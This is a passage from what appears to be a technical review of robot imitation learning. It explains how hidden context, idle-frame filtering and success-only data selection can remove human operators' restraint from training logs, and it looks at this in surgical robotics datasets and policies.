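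Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the hidden information affects which action is right but not how the world responds to actions, and has at least as many possible values as there are actions. Two experts can then leave identical logs even though one follows the best possible policy and the other the worst. Telling them apart requires knowing how common each hidden situation was when the logs were recorded.

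The problem is much easier when the hidden information affects how the world responds but not what counts as success. Any policy that matches the log's overall behaviour is then optimal, as long as the log covers every situation that will occur. A slippery floor might be an example, because it changes how the robot moves but not where it should go. A person behind a door is closer to the dangerous case, because the door opens the same way whether or not anyone is there.

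Tennenholtz and colleagues also show that a policy can still learn the best behaviour from such a log if it receives a reward for good results as it practises. Their tests included a simulated care robot that helps a person dress. But the reward has to reflect the harm the operator was avoiding, and someone has to decide how much that harm counts.

### What the operator knew and what nobody knew

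Some of what a log leaves unexplained was unknown to the operator too. For example, an unexpected gust of wind may push a drone sideways and change its recorded movement. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates information that only the expert had from disturbances that nobody could observe. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls the first privileged information and the second confounding noise.

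If the operator slowed the drone because of a voice, the policy should try to infer that someone is near, but it should ignore slowing caused by a gust. Both appear in the log as unexplained changes of speed. Statistical tests, which a later section describes for hospital triage, can sometimes show that people used information missing from the record.

The method of Shao and colleagues assumes that the recorded action is the expert's intended action plus a disturbance, and that the disturbance has no connection with anything more than k steps earlier. Older history can then give clues to what the expert knew without being contaminated by the present disturbance. Training has two stages:

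1. A model learns to generate the most recent k steps from the history before them.
2. The policy learns from these generated steps, so that its average action matches the expert's average action after the same older history. The disturbances cancel out.

Shao and colleagues tested this in a simulation of airline ticket pricing, where the expert knew about seasonal demand and nobody knew about changes in operating costs. With 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, plain cloning did little better than random pricing, even with access to history. The new method came closest to the expert. But when disturbances lasted 20 steps, it did only about as well as an older method that ignores the expert's private knowledge, because history from 20 steps earlier revealed very little about current demand.

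They also put an upper limit on how far the policy can fall short of the expert. One part of that limit measures how much of the expert's private knowledge cannot be inferred from the history, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. At the doorway, nothing before the voice indicates that someone is there. The method trains the policy to match the expert's average action given the history, which here is again 90 per cent of full speed.

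The method's assumptions suit some machines better than others. Wind may well add a small amount to a steering command, but a decision to stop is harder to describe as an intended movement plus a disturbance. Developers must also know k, or an upper limit for it, and Shao and colleagues say developers generally cannot confirm the value from the log. They do not recommend the method for every setting and say its assumptions often fail in healthcare.

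### Whether more sensors are enough

The obvious response to the car-horn example is to install a microphone, since robots can learn to act on sound. In *Listen Before Act*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to stay still until a box beeped, at a random time between 3 and 12 seconds into the trial, and then pick it up. Moving early or taking more than two seconds to react counted as failure. The arm succeeded in 13 of 15 trials. In *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) also count any task completed before the relevant sound as a failure. Their system succeeded 81 per cent of the time in simulation and 70 per cent across four tasks on a real arm.

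Adding a microphone now cannot restore the sound missing from existing recordings. Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations from many laboratories, contains no sound. Nie and colleagues used another model to generate soundtracks from some of its videos, though they do not treat these as a replacement for real recordings. The generated soundtracks can teach a policy that a visible impact makes a noise, but they cannot recover a voice that left no trace in the images.

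Even if the log includes real sound, the policy may not learn to use it. Demonstrations with different sounds mostly contain the same movements, so a policy can predict most of the log without using the audio. Fan and colleagues found that adding audio to their model raised average success across eight simulated tasks only from 31 to 38 per cent. They then paired demonstrations in which the scene and the robot's position were similar but the sounds and the next actions differed, and trained the model to reproduce the difference in action. This raised average success to 66 per cent. The method depends on having such pairs, so teaching restraint this way would require examples of the same doorway with and without a voice behind it.

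Success on a task does not prove that the policy uses sound either. In the simulated task of waiting for an alarm, a model without audio succeeded 70 per cent of the time. A policy that happens to start late enough will pass. Fan and colleagues therefore changed only the sound and measured whether the predicted action changed. Their model's action changed, while the model without audio could not respond because it has no sound input. This test shows that sound has some effect on the action, but it does not show whether the policy responds correctly.

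A policy that can hear may also respond too late. On the real arm that Nie and colleagues used, the policy could react to a new sound only between chunks of actions, a delay of about 2.3 seconds. A click or beep may last a tenth of a second, so their system keeps a running memory of sound and can respond to a brief noise at the next decision. This does not make the arm stop any sooner. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel more than a metre in 2.3 seconds.

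Most of these tasks also use sound as a signal to begin, so a robot that misses the beep stays still. A robot that misses the signal to hold back at the doorway goes in. Nie and colleagues include a spoken interruption among their seven simulated tasks, which is closer to what restraint requires. But scripted controllers produced the training demonstrations, so the results do not show whether a robot can learn this from human operators, who behave less regularly.

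An additional sensor can make a policy worse. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, describe a simulated ant-like robot in a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, while the learner has only a compass that wind disturbs. During training, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, but when the wind changes, a policy that relies on the compass steers the robot into walls. Methods that used all the inputs almost never reached the goal. Two methods that left out the compass, following the test of Kumor and colleagues, averaged about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate across several tasks. They needed the correct causal diagram and practice in the maze.

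### Whether a longer memory is enough

A longer memory helps when the missing information was visible earlier. When a robot searches drawers for a key, the current image does not show which drawers it has already tried, but past images do. Plain image histories did poorly in the tests by Sobol Mark and colleagues, but average success on the four real tasks rose to 53.6 per cent when a separate vision-language model picked out the important past moments.

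Someone first had to specify which events that model should look for, such as an opened drawer. It also took three to five seconds to answer each query, which is acceptable for remembering a drawer but too slow for noticing a person in the robot's path.

*Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026) states that similar histories must identify what the expert will do next. It adds that this does not ensure that the demonstrations cover every history the learner will meet. The doorway case violates the assumption because the histories before a wait and before an entry are the same. Latching comes from the lack of coverage, since the operator's log contains no history in which the robot started forward on a guess.

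## Removing pauses and failed attempts from robot demonstrations

In the doorway example, the log contained the operator's waits but not the reason for them. Engineers who prepare robot data often delete such waits, a step called idle-frame removal, and they discard attempts that did not finish the task. These steps can help a robot complete more tasks, but they can also erase restraint that the sensors recorded.

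### How the filters work

*MoMaGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns one human demonstration of a household task into many simulated ones. Before training, a filter compares each joint's position with its position five steps later and deletes that stretch if no joint has changed by as much as 0.001. The team attributes the pauses to the interface. Operators steering a simulated robot find depth hard to judge, so they hesitate with the gripper almost still just before they grasp or touch something.

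*SCAP* (Lin, Lyu et al., 2026) applies a broader rule to 300 demonstrations of a real arm assembling model houses. The demonstrations are recorded at 30 frames per second, and a step between consecutive frames counts as idle if every joint turns less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper's opening changes by less than 0.1 mm. *SCAP* deletes idle steps anywhere in a recording, then compares the newly adjacent frames and repeats the process. The rule can remove a pause of any length, even just before or after the gripper opens or closes.

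This threshold is so low that a joint can turn at a fifth of a degree per second and still count as moving. Filtering therefore removes the frames where an operator stops but keeps nearly all of those where the operator only slows down. Which pauses are removed may also depend on the controls. A robot can stay perfectly still when the operator releases a joystick, but a hand on a leader arm may tremble enough to keep the pause in the data.

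*DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for demonstrations that people gave through virtual-reality controls. The filter removes steps with negligible movement or rotation but always keeps changes in the gripper.

*CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses similar filtering on a much larger scale, in preparing about 9,800 hours of real and simulated demonstrations in 2.5 million episodes. Its filter detects static frames from the robot's speed and changes in the image, and keeps what the paper calls "key events". The image check may accidentally preserve some restraint. If an arm waits while someone walks past, the image keeps changing, so the pause may be kept, but if the person stands still, the image may not change and the pause could be cut. The pipeline also cuts late movements back towards the starting position, which it treats as resets. If, near the end of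 a task, an operator backs the arm away from someone, the movement could look much the same and be cut too.

### A two-second check

Here is an invented recording from the shelf-stocking task. The arm takes one second to bring a bottle to a point just short of the shelf. A shopper's hand is in the way, so the operator holds still for two seconds until the hand withdraws, then takes another second to set the bottle down. The rule of Lin and colleagues has this effect:

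| Part of the recording | Largest joint change per step | Steps before filtering | Steps after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.01 radians | 30 | 30 |
| Check | 0.00002 radians | 60 | 0 |
| Move into contact | 0.004 radians | 30 | 30 |
| Whole recording | | 120 (4 seconds) | 60 (2 seconds) |

In their system, the training target for each frame is the robot's position in the next remaining frame, so the end of the approach leads straight into the move towards contact. The arm is in almost the same place on both sides of the cut, so the joint positions don't jump. The camera image does change, because the hand is at the shelf in one frame and gone in the next.

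The filter has removed every frame in which the arm waited in front of the shelf while a hand was there. The only remaining frame with the arm in that position shows a clear shelf and a bottle about to touch it. If the trained policy later brings the arm to that position while a hand is there, this recording gives it no example of waiting, and the closest example shows the arm going ahead.

Lin and colleagues confirm that their cuts do not change the number of gripper openings and closings or make the joints jump too far across a deleted interval. They also warn that these checks do not justify removing waits before contact when a robot is deployed. Their data keeps the original timestamps, so someone could find the deleted pauses, but the exported video runs at an even 30 frames per second, with no gaps where the pauses were.

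### Why engineers delete pauses

The engineers have a strong case when the pause has no visible reason. Suppose the operator in the example had stopped because the camera made depth hard to judge. The log would contain 61 nearly identical images of an arm in front of a shelf. The right action is to stay still in the first 60 and to move in the last.

A policy that sees only the current image cannot tell the sixty-first from the others. If it picks actions at random in those proportions, it will wait two seconds on average, for no purpose. If it always takes the most likely action, it will never move. Many policies instead learn to minimise the absolute difference between the predicted and recorded actions. If such a policy predicts one action at a time, its best prediction is the median action, which is also to stay still, so it will never move either.

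Li and colleagues expect frozen segments to do the most damage to policies with short memories. One of the two policies they trained receives two steps of history, and the other receives only the robot's current state. *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* (2026) describes the same problem with pauses more generally, noting that the current observation is not enough to predict the right action when that action depends on how long the robot has already waited. At 30 to 60 frames per second, pauses and slow movements also fill the dataset with near-duplicates that add training time but little information.

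Removing inactivity has improved results in some tests. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021) reports that a real robot did considerably worse when its training data included episodes that annotators had labelled "do nothing". Such episodes can dominate the training batches and make it harder for the robot to learn what different instructions mean.

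In the shopper example, however, the hand is visible in the 60 frames of waiting and absent from the last one, so a policy can learn from the difference. Keeping a pause is most useful when the reason for it is visible, and most harmful otherwise. The filters above mostly test whether the robot is moving, and none of them detects why it stopped.

### What the pauses mean

*Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence on where pauses occur and what is lost by deleting them. It covers nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting fruit in a bowl or a glass on a rack, with 214 to 616 human demonstrations per task. Successful demonstrations often contained short pauses just before a difficult movement, and the trained policies got stuck in the same places. Idling occurred in 84.9 per cent of the failed episodes.

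The policies' predicted actions varied much less when the policies were idle than when they were moving (an average variance of 0.00038, compared with 0.0023). This suggests that the idle policies were repeating the same small, useless movement rather than wavering between two options.

The team then tried the usual fix, filtering out small actions and having the policy execute 40 actions between observations instead of 20. Idling fell to 3.5 per cent of failures, but the overall success rate often fell too, even after extensive tuning. Chen and colleagues suspect that small actions tend to occur where a task needs precision, so removing even a few makes the robot clumsier. The experiment does not separate the effect of filtering from that of the longer runs of actions, which also make a policy slower to react.

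Their own method keeps the pauses and treats idling as a sign that the robot is stuck:

1. Detect when the joints have barely moved for a set time.
2. Replace the next command with a position partway back towards where the arms started.
3. Let the policy try again from there.

This raised average success in the simulated tasks by 4.4 percentage points, and by almost 10 points on the fruit task. On a real robot hand that had to plug in a connector, a five-centimetre lift after each pause raised success by 15 to 35 points, in sets of 20 trials. That robot's demonstrations came from a trained program and contained no pauses, yet it had idled in 90 per cent of its failures, so cleaning human demonstrations would not have prevented the idling. The team suggests that the robot froze because its surroundings differed from the simulation it had learned in.

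Chen and colleagues and *MoMaGen* both report that pauses cluster just before a grasp or contact. Chen and colleagues attribute the pauses to the difficulty of the movement, while *MoMaGen* attributes them to the operator's poor view. Both explanations may often be true of the same pause, and neither paper reports asking the operators. For restraint, where the pauses occur matters more than why, because the moment before contact is the last chance to avoid touching the wrong thing. Surgeons also slow down on purpose at difficult points, as a later section describes.

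Keeping the pauses in this way would not preserve restraint either. If a policy stopped because a person was reaching in, the detector would classify it as stuck and move the arms. Backing off is safer than continuing, but the policy would then try again even if the person were still there. In a further round of training, the team also makes the policy less likely to repeat movements that led to idling in failed episodes. An episode in which the arm waited for someone until time ran out would count as a failure.

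### Filters that keep some of the waiting

A filter can remove some pauses and keep others. *CrafterDojo* (2025) describes a filter for demonstrations of a survival video game. Half of all recorded actions were inactive, many of them during sleep. The filter removes all inactivity during sleep and, at other times, any run of inactivity shorter than 20 steps. It keeps the longer runs because they include useful waiting, such as standing behind a stone until a skeleton stops shooting arrows. After filtering, only about 3 per cent of actions were inactive, and the trained player scored 97.68, against 95.48 without filtering. However, trained programs rather than people produced the demonstrations. The experiment also did not test removing all the waiting, so it does not show how much the long waits contributed.

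On a robot recording 30 frames per second, a 20-step limit would be two-thirds of a second. It would keep the two-second check at the shelf but delete a half-second glance. It would also keep a two-second pause caused by trouble with depth perception, since the length of a pause alone doesn't show whether the operator was being careful or having difficulty.

*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) changes the pace of a recording instead of deleting frames. It divides the robot's path into two-centimetre intervals and measures the speed in each, including any pauses in the time taken. For an arm that normally moves at 10 centimetres per second, a two-second pause lowers the speed in one interval to about 0.9 centimetres per second. The method then matches the recording's pace to that of other demonstrations, such as ones in which people moved a gripper by hand. It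 could preserve slowness where those people were also slow. A one-time pause for a shopper would probably disappear, and so would ordinary slowing, which the idle-frame rules mostly leave unchanged.

### Keeping only successful attempts

Filtering by outcome can remove restraint from the training data entirely. In another invented example, an operator makes 100 attempts to shelve a bottle, and in 10 of them a shopper reaches in. The operator gives up in 7 of those 10. In the other 3, the operator carries on and shelves the bottle, and nobody happens to get hurt. If the developer keeps only successful attempts, the robot goes ahead in every remaining example with a hand present.

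Developers have a good reason to use this filter, because it also removes fumbled grasps and dropped bottles. Such cleaning can work well, as it did for the winning entry in MetaFine, a 2026 robot competition. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the entry in *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They kept only successful demonstrations and shortened pauses they considered unnecessary. On a bottle-grasping task, they shortened the hesitation and had the arm begin a gradual lift as the gripper closed. The entry scored 96.66 out of 100, and the runner-up scored 94.71.

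This result is limited evidence about human restraint. The demonstrations came from the organisers' official set and from automated expert procedures, so the pauses were not necessarily a person's. The team also changed several things at once and says its comparisons do not isolate the effect of any one of them. The competition measured whether the robot completed its tasks under various instructions, camera angles and lighting, and gave no credit for holding back.

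Zheng and colleagues did use some failures. When a policy got into trouble, they recorded how the expert would continue from there and added the recording to the training data. This is the idea behind DAgger, and it fills some of the gaps that clean demonstrations leave. But they trained only on successful demonstrations, so the policy learned how to recover and finish. Success-only filtering leaves out demonstrations in which the operator puts the bottle down and waits for help, so the policy can't learn from them.

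The same filtering is also applied to data collected without human demonstrations. *Practice Makes Policies* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that collects its own examples, keeps the successful ones and removes their idle frames. When the trained policy runs, the system treats near-stillness as a sign that the policy has finished its part of the task. It then checks whether the task succeeded and may retry, switch to another method or ask a person for help. If the policy stopped to let someone pass, the system would treat it as finished.

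### Operators with nothing to refuse

Some restraint is missing from the logs because the data-collection tasks give operators no reason to hold back. In the work described here, operators stack cups, press coloured buttons and put cubes in a cup. Nobody is in danger, so most pauses are probably safe to delete. The risk comes when a developer applies the same filter to logs from a working shop, or puts a robot trained on cup-stacking into one.

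The pace of the work may also discourage operators from holding back. If the 40 trainers at the Wuhan centre produce all of its 20,000 daily pieces of data, each produces about 500, or roughly one a minute over an eight-hour day. An operator who stopped to consider whether a task was a good idea would produce fewer. Hesitation and long idle periods also count against a recording, as in the earlier examples of the shelf-stocking fleet and Telexistence. Operators may be free to refuse a task, but if recordings are labelled only "success" or "failure", a refusal cannot be distinguished from a dropped bottle.

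*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines what may happen when every instruction in a policy's training data leads to action. Each demonstration normally begins with an instruction and ends when the robot has carried it out, and some developers also remove the steps in which the robot is not moving. The training data therefore contains no examples in which the right response is to stay still.

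The researchers tested six vision-language-action policies in a simulated kitchen, from 200 starting arrangements each. When the instruction was blank, all six moved the arm in every episode, and five completed a task nobody had asked for in 30.5 to 94 per cent of episodes. The researchers also gave two of the policies impossible tasks, such as eating the cream cheese or painting the cabinet red. Both policies moved the arm every time. One completed an unrelated task in 61 per cent of episodes and the other in 73 per cent.

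They then tried three remedies:

- Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six policies. In three of them it increased the number of unrequested tasks.
- An external check compared the policy's first planned movements with those it would make for a blank instruction, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. This worked for five policies. With the sixth, it let some nonsense instructions through and blocked 22 per cent of the real ones.
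- Further training replaced 15 per cent of the instructions with blank, vague or random text and set the correct action to staying still. The policy then completed no tasks when the instruction was blank or meaningless, but in two of three training runs the arm often drifted by five centimetres or more.

The third remedy comes closest to putting restraint back into the data. Its main failure came when an instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen. The retrained policies moved every time and completed a task in 66 to 70 per cent of episodes, about as often as without the extra training. They had learned to stay still for text that did not look like an instruction, but not to check whether the task was possible.

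A blank instruction is also a much simpler reason for a robot to hold back than a shopper's hand. The experiment did not compare training data with and without human pauses, so it cannot show that deleting pauses caused the behaviour.

Examples of not starting may not teach a policy to stop, either. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) found that several policies that did not start a prohibited task would still complete it if they were given control partway through. It proposes taking demonstrations of the prohibited task, assigning a holding position to the states along the way, and training the policy on these together with the normal actions for permitted tasks. Engineers decide in advance which tasks to prohibit and construct the examples of stopping, so the method does not depend on operators having stopped, but it also cannot supply a reason to stop that only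 the operators knew.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies tested whether a policy trained with operators' pauses or abandoned attempts is safer around people than one trained without them, and possibly no published experiment has. Chen and colleagues measured success at the task, *CrafterDojo* measured a game score, and Jang and colleagues measured unwanted movement but did not vary the pauses.

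Such an experiment would start with logs from a place where operators had real reasons to wait. Researchers could train one policy on the full logs, a second with idle frames removed, a third with failed attempts removed and a fourth with both removed. All four would need to execute the same number of actions between observations, so that differences in reaction time did not affect the result. Researchers could then move a dummy hand into the robot's path at different moments, including just before contact. They would have to count needless stops as well as collisions, because a policy could avoid collisions by stopping too often.

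## Surgery: from surgeon-controlled robots to autonomous gallbladder steps

Operators have far stronger reasons to hold back in surgery than when stacking cups. A surgeon using a robot sits at a console, watches video from a camera inside the patient and steers the instruments with hand controls, and the robot can log every movement. But the best-known policy trained on such logs learned from procedures on dead pig organs, and the people who prepared those organs had already made the decisions that most call for restraint.

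### Clipping and cutting without a surgeon

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon must close and cut two small tubes: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that did this part of the operation by itself, using a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. Each tube needs three clips and a cut. Including the first grasp of the gallbladder and the trips back to reload clips or change tools, there are 17 tasks.

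Two policies share the work. The high-level policy turns camera images into instructions in words, and the low-level policy turns an instruction into movements of the tools:

1. The high-level policy names the current task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube.
2. It also produces a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that marks whether the correction is needed.
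3. If the flag is on, the low-level policy follows the correction. Otherwise it follows the task instruction.

The team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders and tested it on eight others. It finished the clipping and cutting on all eight without human intervention. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* show it missing a grasp, overshooting with the clip applier and heading for both tubes at once, then correcting itself. It also coped with blood-like red dye that was absent from its training data. Eight successes in eight attempts are impressive, but the sample is small, and a 95 per cent confidence interval includes a true success rate as low as 63 per cent.

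### The decision before the first clip

The common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, runs close to the cystic duct. A surgeon who mistakes one for the other may cut the wrong duct. *Prevention of bile duct injury* calls this injury life-threatening and reports that its main causes are non-technical, so steadier hands alone would not prevent it.

Surgeons therefore try to obtain the "critical view of safety" before they clip anything. They clear fat and scar tissue from the area around the two tubes, free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and check that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. If inflammation or unusual anatomy makes this impossible, they can stop and ask a colleague, remove only part of the gallbladder to stay away from the dangerous area, or switch to open surgery through a larger cut.

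The data behind SRT-H include none of these choices. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone dissected each organ until the critical view was clear before any recording began. The team also excluded about 10 per cent of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. A surgeon would have particular reason to slow down in those cases. People exercised restraint before the log began, as the shop manager did by keeping the robot switched off until the children had gone.

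The operators had little reason to hesitate over what remained. They were two research assistants without clinical jobs, trained by a surgical resident, and one of them recorded 31 of the 34 organs. To save tissue, they repeated each task many times with clips that did not lock, and placed the scissors around the tube without fully closing them. Only the last repetition used a locking clip or cut the tube. The team later edited the recorded jaw angles so that the scissors closed in the data, which turned repetitions where the operators had held back from cutting into demonstrations of cutting.

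The demonstrations average about four seconds each, based on the total recording time. The team trimmed uninformative moments from the start and end of each recording and checked that it showed a complete and correct task. An operator who looked at the tubes, had doubts and withdrew the clip applier would not have produced a valid recording.

The logs did capture some of the operator's care, because the procedure required it as a movement. Between clips, the operator relaxed the pull on the gallbladder's neck to avoid damaging the tissue. A policy can copy that motion from the log without needing to infer the reason for it.

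A press account by Healthcare in Europe, *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, reports that the robot performed flawlessly although the anatomy varied. But if the eight test organs were selected the same way as the training organs, none had crossed or branching vessels.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did include harder anatomy in *SurgVIL*. They trained policies to cut a tube that already carried three clips, then tested them on gallbladders where the duct and artery had swapped sides or the dissection was incomplete. A surgeon who found the dissection incomplete would normally finish it before cutting. But the policy's task was to cut, so stopping would presumably have counted as a failure. The clips also marked which tube to cut, a decision the critical view is meant to inform.

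### How surgeons slow down

Training on real operations would capture surgeons' judgment only where it affects something the log records. In *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) studied how experienced surgeons switch from routine work to full concentration. They interviewed 28 surgeons for an hour each and watched five specialists in liver, pancreas and bile-duct surgery perform 29 operations, 147 hours in all.

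They found four forms of slowing down. The most obvious is stopping the operation. Surgeons may also remove distractions, or focus harder while the conversation around them continues. The subtlest is "fine-tuning", in which the surgeon carries on while attending to a minor event.

Clark (2010), in *4 Signs of Surgeons' Inattention in the OR*, quotes some of the observations. In one, a trainee was cutting through a liver when the supervising surgeon noticed unusual anatomy, put a hand in the way and faced the ceiling with closed eyes for a few seconds. Asked afterwards, the surgeon joked about consulting "the textbook on the ceiling". In another, a surgeon noticed bleeding and stopped talking while the trainee continued the conversation and music played.

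An instrument log might show the first of these as a few seconds without movement, which the filters in the previous section would delete. It might not show the second at all. *Slowing Down in the OR* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2010) points out that the term "slowing down" is misleading, because the surgeon's hands may keep much the same pace. Most of the signs the observers relied on were in the room's conversation, such as who stopped talking and who asked for quiet.

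A companion paper, *'Slowing down When You Should'* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010), describes what prompts these moments. Surgeons plan some before the operation, because a step is always delicate, such as tying certain blood vessels in the neck, or because the patient's scan showed something abnormal. Others are responses to surprises, such as a tumour stuck to its surroundings. The surgeons said fatigue and confidence also influenced them, so a log of their work would reflect those influences.

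Surgeons sometimes fail to slow down when they should, which Moulton and colleagues call "drifting". In a case Clark quotes, a surgeon carefully exposed an unusually placed artery, then forgot about it half an hour later while chatting and tied it off with the bile duct. According to the researchers, an error is often the only evidence of drifting. A log of smooth, fast movement may therefore come from an attentive expert or a drifting one.

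The moments that deserved caution are also hard to identify. St-Martin (2014), in *Exploring a New Methodological Approach for Capturing the 'Slowing Down' Moments*, showed videos of six gallbladder operations to ten surgeons, each of whom had done more than 250, and asked them to think aloud. Some moments worried most of the surgeons, but the main finding was how much they differed. St-Martin also notes that a surgeon may spot a critical structure and avoid it without doing anything an observer could see. In that case, the instrument's path would not reveal the surgeon's caution.

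The surgeons in both studies were experts, and Moulton and colleagues chose theirs for good judgment, so neither study shows how often ordinary surgeons slow down. In a smaller study, *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations*, Groenier, Christoph and colleagues (2020) observed five radiologists, four of them still in training, and asked them afterwards about moments when they seemed to slow down. The radiologists confirmed that they had slowed down in 13 of 41 consultations. The triggers were puzzling images and unexpected remarks by patients. A log of the images and probe movements would contain the puzzling images but not the patients' remarks.

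More pausing is not always better, and deciding whether to pause itself takes expertise. *The medical pause* (Lee, Szulewski and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that a ten-second pause can improve performance in an emergency, but also gives the example of an emergency caesarean, where there is no time to slow down.

### Sight, touch and the patient's chart

Surgeons base these decisions on several kinds of information, and surgical logs preserve some of it much better than the rest.

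| Source of the judgment | Example | Usual trace in a surgical log |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Bleeding or unusual anatomy | Endoscope video |
| Touch | Tissue that resists a pull | Movement, sometimes motor effort, rarely force |
| The patient's chart | Frailty or an abnormal scan | None |
| Memory of the operation | An artery found half an hour earlier | Earlier video, if the recording is still in one piece |
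| The team | A warning from the anaesthetist | None without sound |

When the surgeon's reason is visible, the policy's input includes it, as in the brake-lamp example, and better training could help the policy use it.

How much a surgeon can feel depends on the equipment. A surgeon with hand-held instruments can feel tissue resist, but most da Vinci consoles convey little or no sense of force, so surgeons who use them learn to judge tension by watching tissue stretch. Logs from those robots lack force readings, but the surgeons worked without them too, so the video contains most of the information they used.

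The patient's chart is unobserved context, because the surgeon has read it and the policy has not. A surgeon interviewed for *Adaptive coordination in surgical teams* described weighing a patient's age and other illnesses before deciding how far to go, with limits on operating time and blood loss. Two patients could look identical through the endoscope even though one needs a shorter operation, and better cameras would not reveal that difference.

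The largest open collection of surgical recordings has most of the same gaps. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 119 datasets from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot into 780 hours of video with matching records of the instruments' movement. About 499 of those hours come from operations on people, so many of the operators had a patient to protect.

The collection includes stereo video, wrist cameras, depth and ultrasound. The paper names force measurements in only one dataset, which concerns ultrasound scanning rather than surgery. Its list of signals does not include operating-room sound, patients' records or surgeons' reasons for stopping. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that in clinical operations the next action is not clear from a single image, since it also depends on what happened earlier, the patient's history and the surgeon's preferences.

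Splitting the recordings into short episodes may make the problem worse. The 122 hours of hysterectomies, for instance, are split into 7,432 episodes of about a minute each. A policy that learns from one episode at a time could not connect a surgeon's caution to an artery found half an hour earlier.

Five of the datasets record where the operator was looking, 120 times a second. If a surgeon glances at a structure and then steers around it, the gaze data might reveal some of the hidden caution that St-Martin described, though it would not explain why the surgeon made that decision.

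### What a model trained on the collection can do

Nelson and colleagues used 601 hours of the collection to train GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model for surgery. They tested it on a silicone pad, where it had to pick up a needle, hand it from one instrument to the other, push it through, pull it out and tie a knot. GR00T-H completed the whole sequence in 5 of 20 trials, and the three other models never completed it. The gap widened most at pushing the needle through the pad. GR00T-H got past that step in 12 trials, compared with 4, 4 and 1 for the others.

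They then tested 29 steps of suturing on pork belly, ten times each. The average success rate was 64 per cent. The model tied every knot, but at the two cutting steps it cut the thread in only 2 and 3 of 10 attempts. They tested each step separately, so this average is not the chance of finishing a suture.

These tests measured whether the model could do the task, and none rewarded it for stopping. The researchers say the model cannot detect or respond to torn tissue, a failed instrument or a patient who moves, and that its performance on living tissue is still unknown. They also say the collection consists mostly of successful demonstrations and ask for more failures in future data, mainly to improve simulators that predict what an action will do.

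Operations on people with one robot, the Versius, supplied most of the recorded hours, but the team capped all Versius data at 20 per cent of training steps so that no single robot or type of operation would dominate. The cap makes sense for a model meant to work on many robots, though it limited the role of operations on people, where the most was at stake. Most of the training came from other recordings, many of them made on practice models or dead tissue.

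### Teaching a surgical robot to recover and to stop

SRT-H's training data includes 5,155 demonstrations, about 28 per cent of the total, in which the operator deliberately began with the tools in the wrong place and then showed how to correct the error. These demonstrations directly address distribution shift and, unlike DAgger, do not require the policy to make its own mistakes first.

However, every recovery ends with the task complete, as with the competition entry in the previous section. None shows the robot what to do if it cannot tell which tube is the duct, and no recovery can undo a cut through the common bile duct.

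Spoken correction could fill part of this gap. A surgeon who knows from the chart that a patient is frail could instruct the robot accordingly, so the policy would not have to infer it. The corrections in *SRT-H* tell the robot where to move its tools, and further training can teach the high-level policy to issue such corrections itself. An instruction to give up and prepare for open surgery would presumably need its own demonstrations. If the robot cut as quickly as its demonstrators did, the surgeon would also have only about four seconds to notice a mistake and object.

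More sensors could record more of what surgeons respond to. *Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2023), which covers practice operations on pig livers, includes the effort exerted by the robot's joints, which indirectly indicates resistance. *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2024) has recordings from seven surgeons and logs every pedal they pressed, which would show when a surgeon disconnected the hand controls or moved the camera for a better look. *ImitateCholec* lists positions, joint angles and jaw openings, but no effort or force.

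Instruments that measure force at the tip would be more direct. They would help most if the surgeon could also feel the force, because otherwise the surgeon's restraint would not depend on it. As with sound, a policy might still not learn to use the new signal.

Hospitals already record some of what happens around the operating table. *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency*, a review of operating-room recorders, describes studies of how teams behave when something goes wrong, and one study that used a surgeon's heart rate as a sign of stress in 25 operations. Matching such recordings to instrument logs might reveal moments of concern that don't show up in the logs alone. Heart rate would not identify the cause of the stress, and patients and staff would have good reason to care who could use the recordings.

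Another approach is to leave the policy unchanged and add a separate model, which could check the video for the critical view and block the first clip until the view was adequate. This would not depend on the policy having learned restraint from its demonstrations, and it suits a judgment made largely by sight.

The check would have to be very reliable. Current results are modest even for recognising which phase an operation is in, which is easier than judging whether it is safe to continue. Nelson and colleagues trained a model to recognise phases from video of gallbladder operations. It was right about 65 per cent of the time, and 56 per cent for individual gestures.

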